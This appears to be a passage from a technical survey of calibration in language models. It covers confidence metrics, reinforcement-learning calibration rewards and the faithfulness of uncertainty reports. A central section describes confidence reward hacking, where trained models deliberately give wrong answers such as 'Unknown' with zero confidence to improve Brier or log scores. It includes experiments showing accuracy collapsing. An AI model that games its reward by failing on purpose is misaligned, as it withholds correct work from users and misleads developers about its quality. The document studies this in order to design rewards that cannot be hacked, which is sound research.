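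The wording of the answer can have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers with the single token "Canberra" and gives it a probability of 0.5, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities is also 0.5. If a tuned model puts the same token in a six-token sentence and gives each of the other five tokens a probability of 0.99, the mean rises to 0.88, even though the probability of "Canberra" is still 0.5.

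Stated confidence avoids the problem of token probabilities, but it depends on whose answer the model is rating. Kim and Kang had models rate answers and found that a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong one. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted form of a correct answer with a more common one raised confidence by 0.114.

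To remove the effect of better or worse answers, a researcher might ask the base and tuned models to rate the same set of answers. But if the tuned model wrote that set, it is rating its own answers, in its own wording, while the base model is rating another model's. The tuned model could then look more confident even if training had not changed its judgement. Having each model rate its own answers avoids this problem, but then any change in accuracy affects both ECE and the Brier score.

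Multiple-choice questions reduce these problems because every model picks from the same few letters. In that format, changing the prompt moved Kim and Kang's ECE comparison by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and by much more for Qwen3.5-9B. The early comparisons of option letters in Anthropic's models and GPT-4 are therefore probably less affected by the prompt than recent studies of open-ended answers, though they cover a narrower kind of question.

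## Which scores can a model game when it is trained on them?

A strictly proper score is safe to train on if the answers are fixed, because then only the confidence report can change the score. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the whole response, so training can change the answers too. The model can then improve its Brier score by giving answers that are easier to predict as right or wrong, and the easiest are those certain to be wrong. If a model answers "Unknown" when asked for Australia's capital and reports a confidence of 0, its report is perfectly calibrated and its Brier penalty is zero.

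Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Unlike a model that exaggerates its confidence or always reports the base rate, a model that does this reports its confidence honestly every time.

### Failing on purpose

The earlier model, with its 50 easy questions (0.9) and 50 hard ones (0.3), could give a nonsense answer to every hard question and keep its reports honest by giving those answers a confidence of 0.

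| Measure | Tries every question | Fails the hard ones on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Thresholded accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | 80% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| Log score | 0.468 | 0.163 |

The model now gets 15 fewer questions right, and plain accuracy is the only metric that falls. Every confidence metric improves or stays perfect. The reports are even more informative than before, since a user can be certain that half of the answers are wrong.

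### How much a right answer must earn

As a remedy, *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model tries its best and reports its true chance p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². If it deliberately fails and reports a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. So trying gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above 0, and that reward rises with p.

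This depends on the balance between the two parts. A deliberate failure earns 0 under all of these rewards:

| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt | When failing on purpose pays |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −p(1 − p) | Whenever p is between 0 and 1 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | p² | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | p(2p − 1) | When p is below 0.5 |
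| Correctness minus the log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | When p is below about 0.648 |

On the hard questions, where p is 0.3, an honest attempt earns 0.09 under the second reward, −0.12 under the third and −0.31 under the fourth. A model trained on the third or fourth reward would earn more by giving up on those questions and answering only the easy ones.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves a general version of this result. The points for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong answer at every confidence c. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so one point is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

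Tan and colleagues extend the proof to rewards in which the bonus for correctness can depend on the stated confidence. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. A reward is non-hackable, in their terms, if it meets three requirements:

- higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one
- reporting the true chance p gives the best expected reward
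- the best expected reward never falls as p rises

They prove that a smooth reward meets all three exactly when two conditions hold. One is that the slopes of the two functions satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, with neither ratio positive. This makes the reward proper, because the expected reward, pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), stops rising exactly where c equals p.

The other condition is that, at the lowest confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Small changes in c near the honest report barely affect a model's expected reward. So as an honest model's chance p of being right improves, its expected reward rises at the rate f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. This gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a developer only needs to check it there.

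If the score is correctness minus the Brier score, a right answer given with confidence c scores 2c more than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. This difference is never negative. Doubling the Brier penalty changes it to 4c − 1. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer then scores 0.6 less than a wrong one, so a model that is going to report 0.1 scores higher if its answer is wrong.

Rewarding correctness alone also passes this test, because the confidence number has no effect on the reward. Tan and colleagues therefore also define a strict version, in which the honest report must be the single best report. A reward of correctness minus the Brier score passes the strict version.

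### Hacking in practice

Tan and colleagues then tested whether models learn to exploit bad rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA, in which a model must answer questions from supplied sources. The modified version removes two sources at random, which makes a question harder if the answer depended on one of them.

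These are the percentages of right answers after training. Where there are three numbers, they are for easy, medium and hard questions:

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
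| Correctness minus log | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
| Minus Brier, or minus log | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

When the score gave no points for correctness, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. By the end of some runs, it was replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On modified HotpotQA, the two combinations that a model can game reduced accuracy most on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. Doubling the Brier penalty cut the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log score, which makes giving up worthwhile over a wider range of chances of being right, reduced accuracy more at every level of difficulty.

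The theory is less successful at predicting which datasets are vulnerable. On DeepMath, both hackable combinations drove accuracy to zero even on the easy questions, of which the correctness-only model got 53% right. The model presumably had well over a 50% chance of getting some of those questions right, so it scored less by giving up on all of them than it could have. On BigMath, doubling the Brier penalty did almost no harm, even on hard questions with an average accuracy of 32%. Perhaps the model solved some of these almost every time and the rest almost never, in which case giving up on the rest would lose few right answers. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

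They also trained Qwen 3 4B on two of the datasets and Gemma 4 E2B on one, and report results that largely match the theory.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, saw a similar failure when they tested SaySelf, an earlier method whose reward they describe as the Brier score alone. On their own test questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got 37.2% right before training, 45.9% after training for correctness and 13.1% after training with SaySelf. SaySelf also gave the lowest ECE of the eight methods they compared on that model, 0.060, so a ranking by calibration error would have put it first.

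The same reward had a less obvious effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, but training for correctness brought it to 66.6%. Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking can go unnoticed if overall accuracy rises during training. A developer can check for it by training a second copy on correctness alone and comparing the two at each level of difficulty.

### Giving up as a choice

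Replying "Unknown" isn't always bad, since a developer may want a model to abstain when it is unlikely to be right. Doubling the Brier penalty rewards the model for abstaining when its chance of being right is below 0.5.

Tan and colleagues describe how to build in such a threshold deliberately. The developer starts with a safe reward, picks a confidence level, and subtracts from each of f and g its value at that level. If the safe reward is correctness minus the Brier score and the chosen level is 0.25, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes (p − 0.25)².

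However, a model that gives up and reports 0 earns 0.0625, and an honest attempt earns more than that only when p, the chance of a correct answer, is above 0.5. The chosen level of 0.25 is where the expected reward for an honest attempt stops falling and begins to rise. A developer who wanted the model to attempt every question with p above 0.25 would find it giving up on those with p between 0.25 and 0.5.

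### Making the log score safe

Limiting how extreme confidence reports can be does not by itself stop a model from gaming the log score. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. This capped the log penalty at about 5.3, but the model still hacked the reward. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earned 1 − 5.3 = −4.3, while a wrong one earned almost 0.

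The penalty's weight must also be small enough. Multiplying the log score by 1/5.3 raises the reward for a right answer at the lowest confidence to 0, so the model no longer gains by being wrong. With this weight, accuracy on modified HotpotQA was 63%, 42% and 21% at the three levels of difficulty, almost the same as when the reward was for correctness alone. On DeepMath, accuracy was 53%, 41% and 43%, instead of zero.

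A looser limit requires a smaller weight. With the cap of 13.8 mentioned earlier, the weight could be at most about 0.07.

### Averaging over penalties

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same safe rewards with a different goal. They wanted a model to have the behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which means it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a given threshold t.

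Wu and colleagues first tried putting the threshold t in the prompt. For each training question, they drew t at random, told the model the penalty for a wrong answer, and rewarded it accordingly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems, but the threshold hardly affected how often it abstained. The model abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and was still overconfident at the strictest threshold. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

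They then asked the model for an answer and a confidence c, and left the decision to a rule that withholds the answer if c is below t. With the scores rescaled, an accepted answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a withheld answer earns 2t − 1. The reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

- a right answer earns 1 at every threshold up to c and 2t − 1 above it, for an average of 2c − c²
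- a wrong answer earns −1 up to c and 2t − 1 above it, for an average of −c²

Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is exactly correctness minus the Brier score.

The derivation also shows why a model can't gain from wrong answers under this reward, as it can under the Brier score alone. At any threshold, a withheld answer gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, and an accepted answer gets more if it is right, so being wrong never helps. The weighted version of thresholded accuracy penalizes the model for withholding a right answer but not for withholding a wrong one, so the model can avoid the penalty by making the answer wrong. The Brier score averages these penalties over all thresholds, so a model can game it the same way.

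The thresholds don't have to count equally. Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. This produced a log score with limited reports and a small weight, almost identical to the one that proved safe in the experiments above. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted average of this kind, plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

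The weights affect which mistakes a model tends to make. Tan and colleagues tested a range of non-hackable rewards, some more lenient towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. The trained models' average confidence shifted in the expected direction, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the required format.

Wu and colleagues measure how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model may abstain, averaged over thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, their 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This gain is relative to each model's own starting ratio, so the small model could gain more and still give more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right.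 Calibration error alone can't show whether the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What the combined reward achieves

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and then states a confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO, but left out the division by each group's standard deviation, the step that Bereket and Leskovec linked to overconfidence.

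One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, so the appropriate level of confidence varied between questions. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems, all with numerical answers so that a program could grade them almost perfectly.

The table compares RLCR with training for correctness only. The first four rows are for models trained on HotpotQA, and the last four for models trained on mathematics:

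| Test | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other tests | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
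| Five other tests | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Five other tests | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The correctness-only model's confidence reports on HotpotQA were nearly useless. It got 37% of the questions wrong, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its training had never involved stating a confidence, so the researchers added a request for one at the end of its response.

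RLCR improved both the scale of the confidence reports and their ranking, but most of the gain in Brier score on HotpotQA came from scale. RLCR scored 0.21, modestly better than the score of about 0.235 from an uninformative report of 0.62 for every answer. On unfamiliar tests, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on average.

A separate model, trained only to judge the correctness-only model's answers, did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better on mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.78. It did worse than RLCR on the unfamiliar tests, and running a second model takes a lot of extra compute. Adding a short phase of imitation training before RLCR raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 as well, but accuracy on the five unfamiliar tests fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

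The researchers tested the reward and the written analysis separately and found that the reward accounted for most of the improvement. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model's confidence numbers should also be consistent with each other. If a model gives several different answers to the same question and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 1. On unfamiliar tests they were often above 1, though closer to it than those of the model trained only for correctness.

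### The cost in accuracy

The proof that effort is always rewarded describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLCR improves calibration but lowers accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% when they rewarded only correctness.

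Most other comparisons found a smaller cost:

| Study and test | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Tan and colleagues, DeepMath (easy) | 53.1% | 51.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9% | 43.3% |
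| Ma and colleagues, MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, RLCR lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose on three of the tests and fell on the two AIME tests, which have just 30 problems each. Asking for a confidence seems to have lowered accuracy more than RLCR did, since the correctness-only model's average fell from 60.4% to 57.4% when it had to state one. Ma and colleagues report a larger drop on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, from 32.0% to 26.7%.

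The form of the reward may explain why accuracy falls most on hard problems. When the reward depends only on correctness, a right answer always earns one point more than a wrong one. With RLCR it earns 2c more, where c is the stated confidence, so the incentive to be right is weaker when c is below 0.5 and stronger when it is above. In the mathematics results of Ma and colleagues, accuracy fell on the two tests where it had been below 50% and rose on the three where it had been above.

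Another reward tested by Tan and colleagues fits this explanation and shows that a strictly non-hackable reward can still give a model too little incentive to answer correctly. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so at low confidence the gap between the two is only about half of RLCR's. Accuracy on easy, medium and hard DeepMath questions was 33%, 23% and 29%, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% when training rewarded correctness only. On the other datasets, accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower.

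Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident solutions are more often right. Producing those solutions less often lowers its average confidence, which improves calibration, but it also lowers accuracy. They prove that training for calibration and training for accuracy then push the model in opposite directions. The proof concerns a single step of training, so it doesn't contradict the result that the best policy under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated.

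### Keeping confidence training away from the answers

If the confidence reward can't affect a model's answers, training on that reward won't teach the model to give wrong ones. *ConfTuner* trains on answers the model has already given. A program grades each answer, and the Brier penalty then applies only to the confidence number.

The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC also improved, so the models were not just reporting the base rate. The improvement in ranking persisted when the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number.

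Training confidence reports on fixed answers removes the incentive to fail, but it can still change the model's answers by accident, because the same weights produce the answers and the reports. The reports may also become outdated if the model's answers are still improving.

Ma and colleagues instead train the answer and the confidence report at once but reward them separately. One reward, based on correctness, applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second applies only to the confidence report tokens. Their model got 41.6% right on AIME 2024, close to the correctness-only result, and its ECE was 0.188, compared with 0.224 for RLCR. When they merged the two rewards, average accuracy over the five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and average ECE doubled to 0.258. When they trained the confidence reports on older answers instead of fresh ones, accuracy fell to 56.3%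 and ECE rose to 0.223.

Some reinforcement learning methods already include a separate confidence estimate. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will get. If the reward is correctness and the critic learns by minimising squared error, its prediction is a confidence estimate trained on the Brier score. Wu and colleagues found this estimate to be a strong baseline. The critic's error doesn't count towards the reward for the answer, so the model can't increase its reward by giving answers whose correctness is easy to predict.

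### Rewards that are safe but not proper

Protecting the answers doesn't ensure honest confidence reports. Ma and colleagues use a confidence reward equal to minus the absolute difference between the report and a target. When the target is the outcome, this score is improper and favours reports of 0 or 1.

Their target softens this by combining whether the particular answer is right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If the two count equally and the model gets 70% of its attempts right, the target is about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its attempts are right does best by reporting 0.85, the more common target. If the score used the squared difference instead, the best report would be 0.7.

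The results don't show the exaggeration this would predict. Average ECE was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. Using only the share of right attempts as the target should have made the model report its confidence more honestly, but it raised ECE to 0.209. Training evidently stopped well short of the best policy for these rewards, so the rewards' incentives don't reliably predict what the model learned.

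The reward Yang and colleagues propose is close to thresholded accuracy. The model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as certain. It earns one point for a right answer. It also earns a bonus if it was certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and loses the amount of that bonus otherwise. A further term rewards right answers to questions the model used to get wrong every time, and penalises wrong answers to questions it used to get right every time.

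Leaving that last term aside, a model gains nothing by failing on purpose as long as the bonus is no more than half a point, because a right answer with low confidence then earns at least as much as a wrong one. But the reward is the same for a 6 as for a 10.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B nevertheless had a lower ECE with this reward than with RLCR on the study's own test questions (0.076 against 0.109), and its accuracy and AUROC were similar. Llama-3.2-3B answered more questions correctly with this reward than with RLCR (49.1% against 43.3%), but its ECE was about twice as high (0.142 against 0.072) and its AUROC was lower (0.734 against 0.799).

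## Does a good score show that a model reports its own uncertainty?

Every metric so far compares reports with outcomes, regardless of how the reports were produced. Honest scores well by reporting 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones. Anyone with a list of the easy questions could produce the same numbers without knowing anything about the model's state when it answered. A model could also score well by using cues such as how obscure the names in a question are or the model's usual accuracy on the topic.

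### Predicting a model from outside

If a model has private information about its own errors, it should predict them better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about as well. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence by itself.

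In their other, more telling experiment, they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC for judging answers was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own token-based confidence, and its ECE was below 0.03 on both models in the main comparison. Although Qwen3-8B had training that Llama lacked, it had no access to Llama's internal state.

Models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's errors are a good predictor of another's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that three small models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On full test sets, probes on another model's activations mostly predicted a model's errors as well as probes on its own activations. On questions where two models' results differed, probes on the model's own activations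 did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

That test is biased against the outside probes, because anything they pick up about their own model's success favors the wrong prediction on those questions. But there was no advantage in mathematics, which suggests that this bias alone doesn't explain the result for facts.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question in one conversation and whether they knew the answer in another. Gemini 3 Flash's claim to know or not know matched whether its answer was right 90.71% of the time, the highest rate among three proprietary models. This rate is thresholded accuracy again, and always claiming to know would have scored 92.68%. The published figures imply that Gemini claimed to know 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. It came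 last of the three on a measure that corrects for a general tendency to answer yes.

Even with a correction for that tendency, a model could still score well by relying on difficulty cues, for example by claiming ignorance whenever a question looks obscure. Park and colleagues therefore also taught a model fictional facts, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its self-assessment improved on the fictional facts too, although that training hadn't included them.

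Models' stated confidence may be especially prone to reflect surface signs of a question's difficulty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) compares stated confidence with models' choices in a game where they either answer a question or delegate it. In most cases, stated confidence was more closely related to these surface signs than the choices were.

### Two signals in one number

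Yax and colleagues studied what models learn when training rewards accurate self-prediction. They defined a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They attached a probe to a copy of each of their ten models and trained the copy to predict that accuracy before answering, penalizing squared error. The copy only made predictions, so it could not improve its score by giving worse answers.

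The test questions covered topics left out of training. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probe's number afterwards. Part of that rise may come from switching from words to a probe, since the researchers never asked a trained model to state its confidence in words.

Output consistency is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence after training correlated at 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. On many of those questions the model reported high confidence, and it never reported less than 25%, the accuracy of a random guess.

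Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test topic, easy multiplication, was close to training topics such as easy addition and harder multiplication. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed consistency again. Across individual questions, too, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from the training data.

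Yax and colleagues compare confidence reports that follow consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state. Reports that follow accuracy are more like third-person knowledge, because the model learns from a record of past performance, as an outside observer might. The most accurate reports in the study therefore seem to rely least on introspection. The study tested fairly small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

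Basing confidence on consistency is still a sensible response to a proper score. If a model can't distinguish its firm mistakes from its firm knowledge, it minimizes its expected penalty by giving both the same confidence, equal to their combined accuracy.

### Errors that a pooled score hides

An invented example shows how this can improve a Brier score while making the worst errors look safer. A model answers 100 four-choice questions. On 80 of them, it gives the same answer each time it is asked, and it gets 72 right and 8 wrong. On the other 20, it picks at random and gets 5 right. Before training, it reports 0.77 confidence, its overall accuracy, on every question. After training, it reports 0.9 on the 80 questions it answers consistently and 0.25 on the other 20.

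| Kind of question | Questions | Report before | Report after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Always wrong | 8 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.593 | 0.810 |
| Random pick | 20 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.458 | 0.188 |
| All questions | 100 | | | 0.177 | 0.110 |

The pooled score improves by more than a third, and the new reports are perfectly calibrated, since 72 of the 80 answers reported at 0.9 are right. But confidence in the eight firm mistakes has risen from 0.77 to 0.9, and those eight now account for 59% of the total penalty.

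Splitting the score into reliability and resolution wouldn't reveal the firm mistakes, because that method groups answers by reported confidence, and the firm mistakes have the same reported confidence as 72 right answers. The grader needs to group the answers differently, for example by asking each question many times and plotting its reported confidence against its share of right answers, which is close to what Yax and colleagues did. The firm mistakes then appear as points with high confidence and an accuracy of zero.

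Picking out the questions a model got wrong in a single run would be misleading, because some of those errors may be bad luck. The same problem affects Humanity's Last Exam, which kept questions because models had failed them. Asking each question repeatedly separates bad luck from questions the model always gets wrong. Grouping questions by topic takes less compute, and it works if the consistent mistakes cluster in a few topics.

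### Matching the model instead of the world

Faithful calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define internal confidence by how consistently the model would answer if asked again. A model that faithfully says "I am confident" would probably repeat its answer, while one that faithfully says "I am uncertain" might well contradict itself.

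Researchers can measure whether a model reports its own uncertainty without knowing the right answers. They estimate its internal confidence from how much its sampled answers agree, then compare that estimate with the number it states or with a rating of how decisive its wording sounds.

In the invented example, internal confidence is 1 on the 80 consistent answers and 0.25 on the random picks. Here are four ways of reporting on the same answers:

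| Reporter | Always right | Always wrong | Random pick | Brier score | ECE | Average gap from internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Rescaled consistency | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Knows its mistakes | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.08 |

The faithful reporter is miscalibrated because it claims certainty on 80 answers and 8 of them are wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. The base-rate reporter is calibrated but unfaithful. The last reporter has by far the best Brier score because it departs from the model's internal confidence on exactly the eight questions where that confidence is misplaced.

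Yona and colleagues think faithfulness is a more achievable target than separating all of a model's errors from its correct answers. A faithful report only has to match something the model already contains, while the model may lack the information needed for that separation. In their simulation of a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. They acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent the truth internally and that researchers need better probes to find it.

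The definition also relies on sampling to measure internal confidence. Token probabilities and activations are internal signals too, and a report could be faithful to one of these signals but not to another.

### Do uncertainty words have stable meanings?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. The paper averaged each model's internal confidence over the sentences containing a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted internal confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

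The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. Even the smaller errors are less impressive than they look, because the averages for different phrases were close together. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error within a dataset, but its phrases were among the least distinct.

The order of the phrases seemed more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But much of that correlation came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan included only hedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

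For several models, the internal confidence behind the same phrase was also higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "I think" from such a model reflects more confidence on an easy test than on a hard one, so a reader can't match the phrase to a fixed level of confidence.

### Training for faithfulness

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state numbers that match their internal confidence. The method works as follows:

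1. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence number for each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate internal confidence from the agreement among samples and reward numbers close to it. The reward also covers correct answers, calibration against outcomes and the required format.
3. The model predicts how faithful its own numbers are.
4. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training gives extra weight to those where this prediction was accurate.

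The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The last column is the Brier score of the model's internal confidence, not of the numbers it stated:

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B, without step 4 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
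| Llama3.1-8B, full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, without step 4 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

The two proprietary models expressed their uncertainty in words, with a prompt meant to help. When another model rewrote the small trained models' numbers as words, the trained models scored 0.82 and 0.83, still higher than the proprietary models' scores.

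Adding step 4 made Llama's reports more faithful to its internal confidence, but that internal confidence predicted correctness less well. GPT-5 and the fully trained Qwen have the same Brier score but very different faithfulness. A developer who looked at only one of these columns could easily choose the wrong model for their purpose.

Models may also be able to game faithfulness, because its target is the model's own behaviour. A model that learned to repeat one answer every time and claim certainty would be perfectly faithful, however often it was wrong. Liu and colleagues' method discourages this by rewarding correctness and outcome calibration.

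### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence can reflect an internal state rather than the chance that its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The models had no information about this second stage when they stated their confidence.

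Across four models and two tests, confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels was better at predicting whether the model would later abstain than whether its answer was correct, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.018. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low could produce such a gap even if its confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

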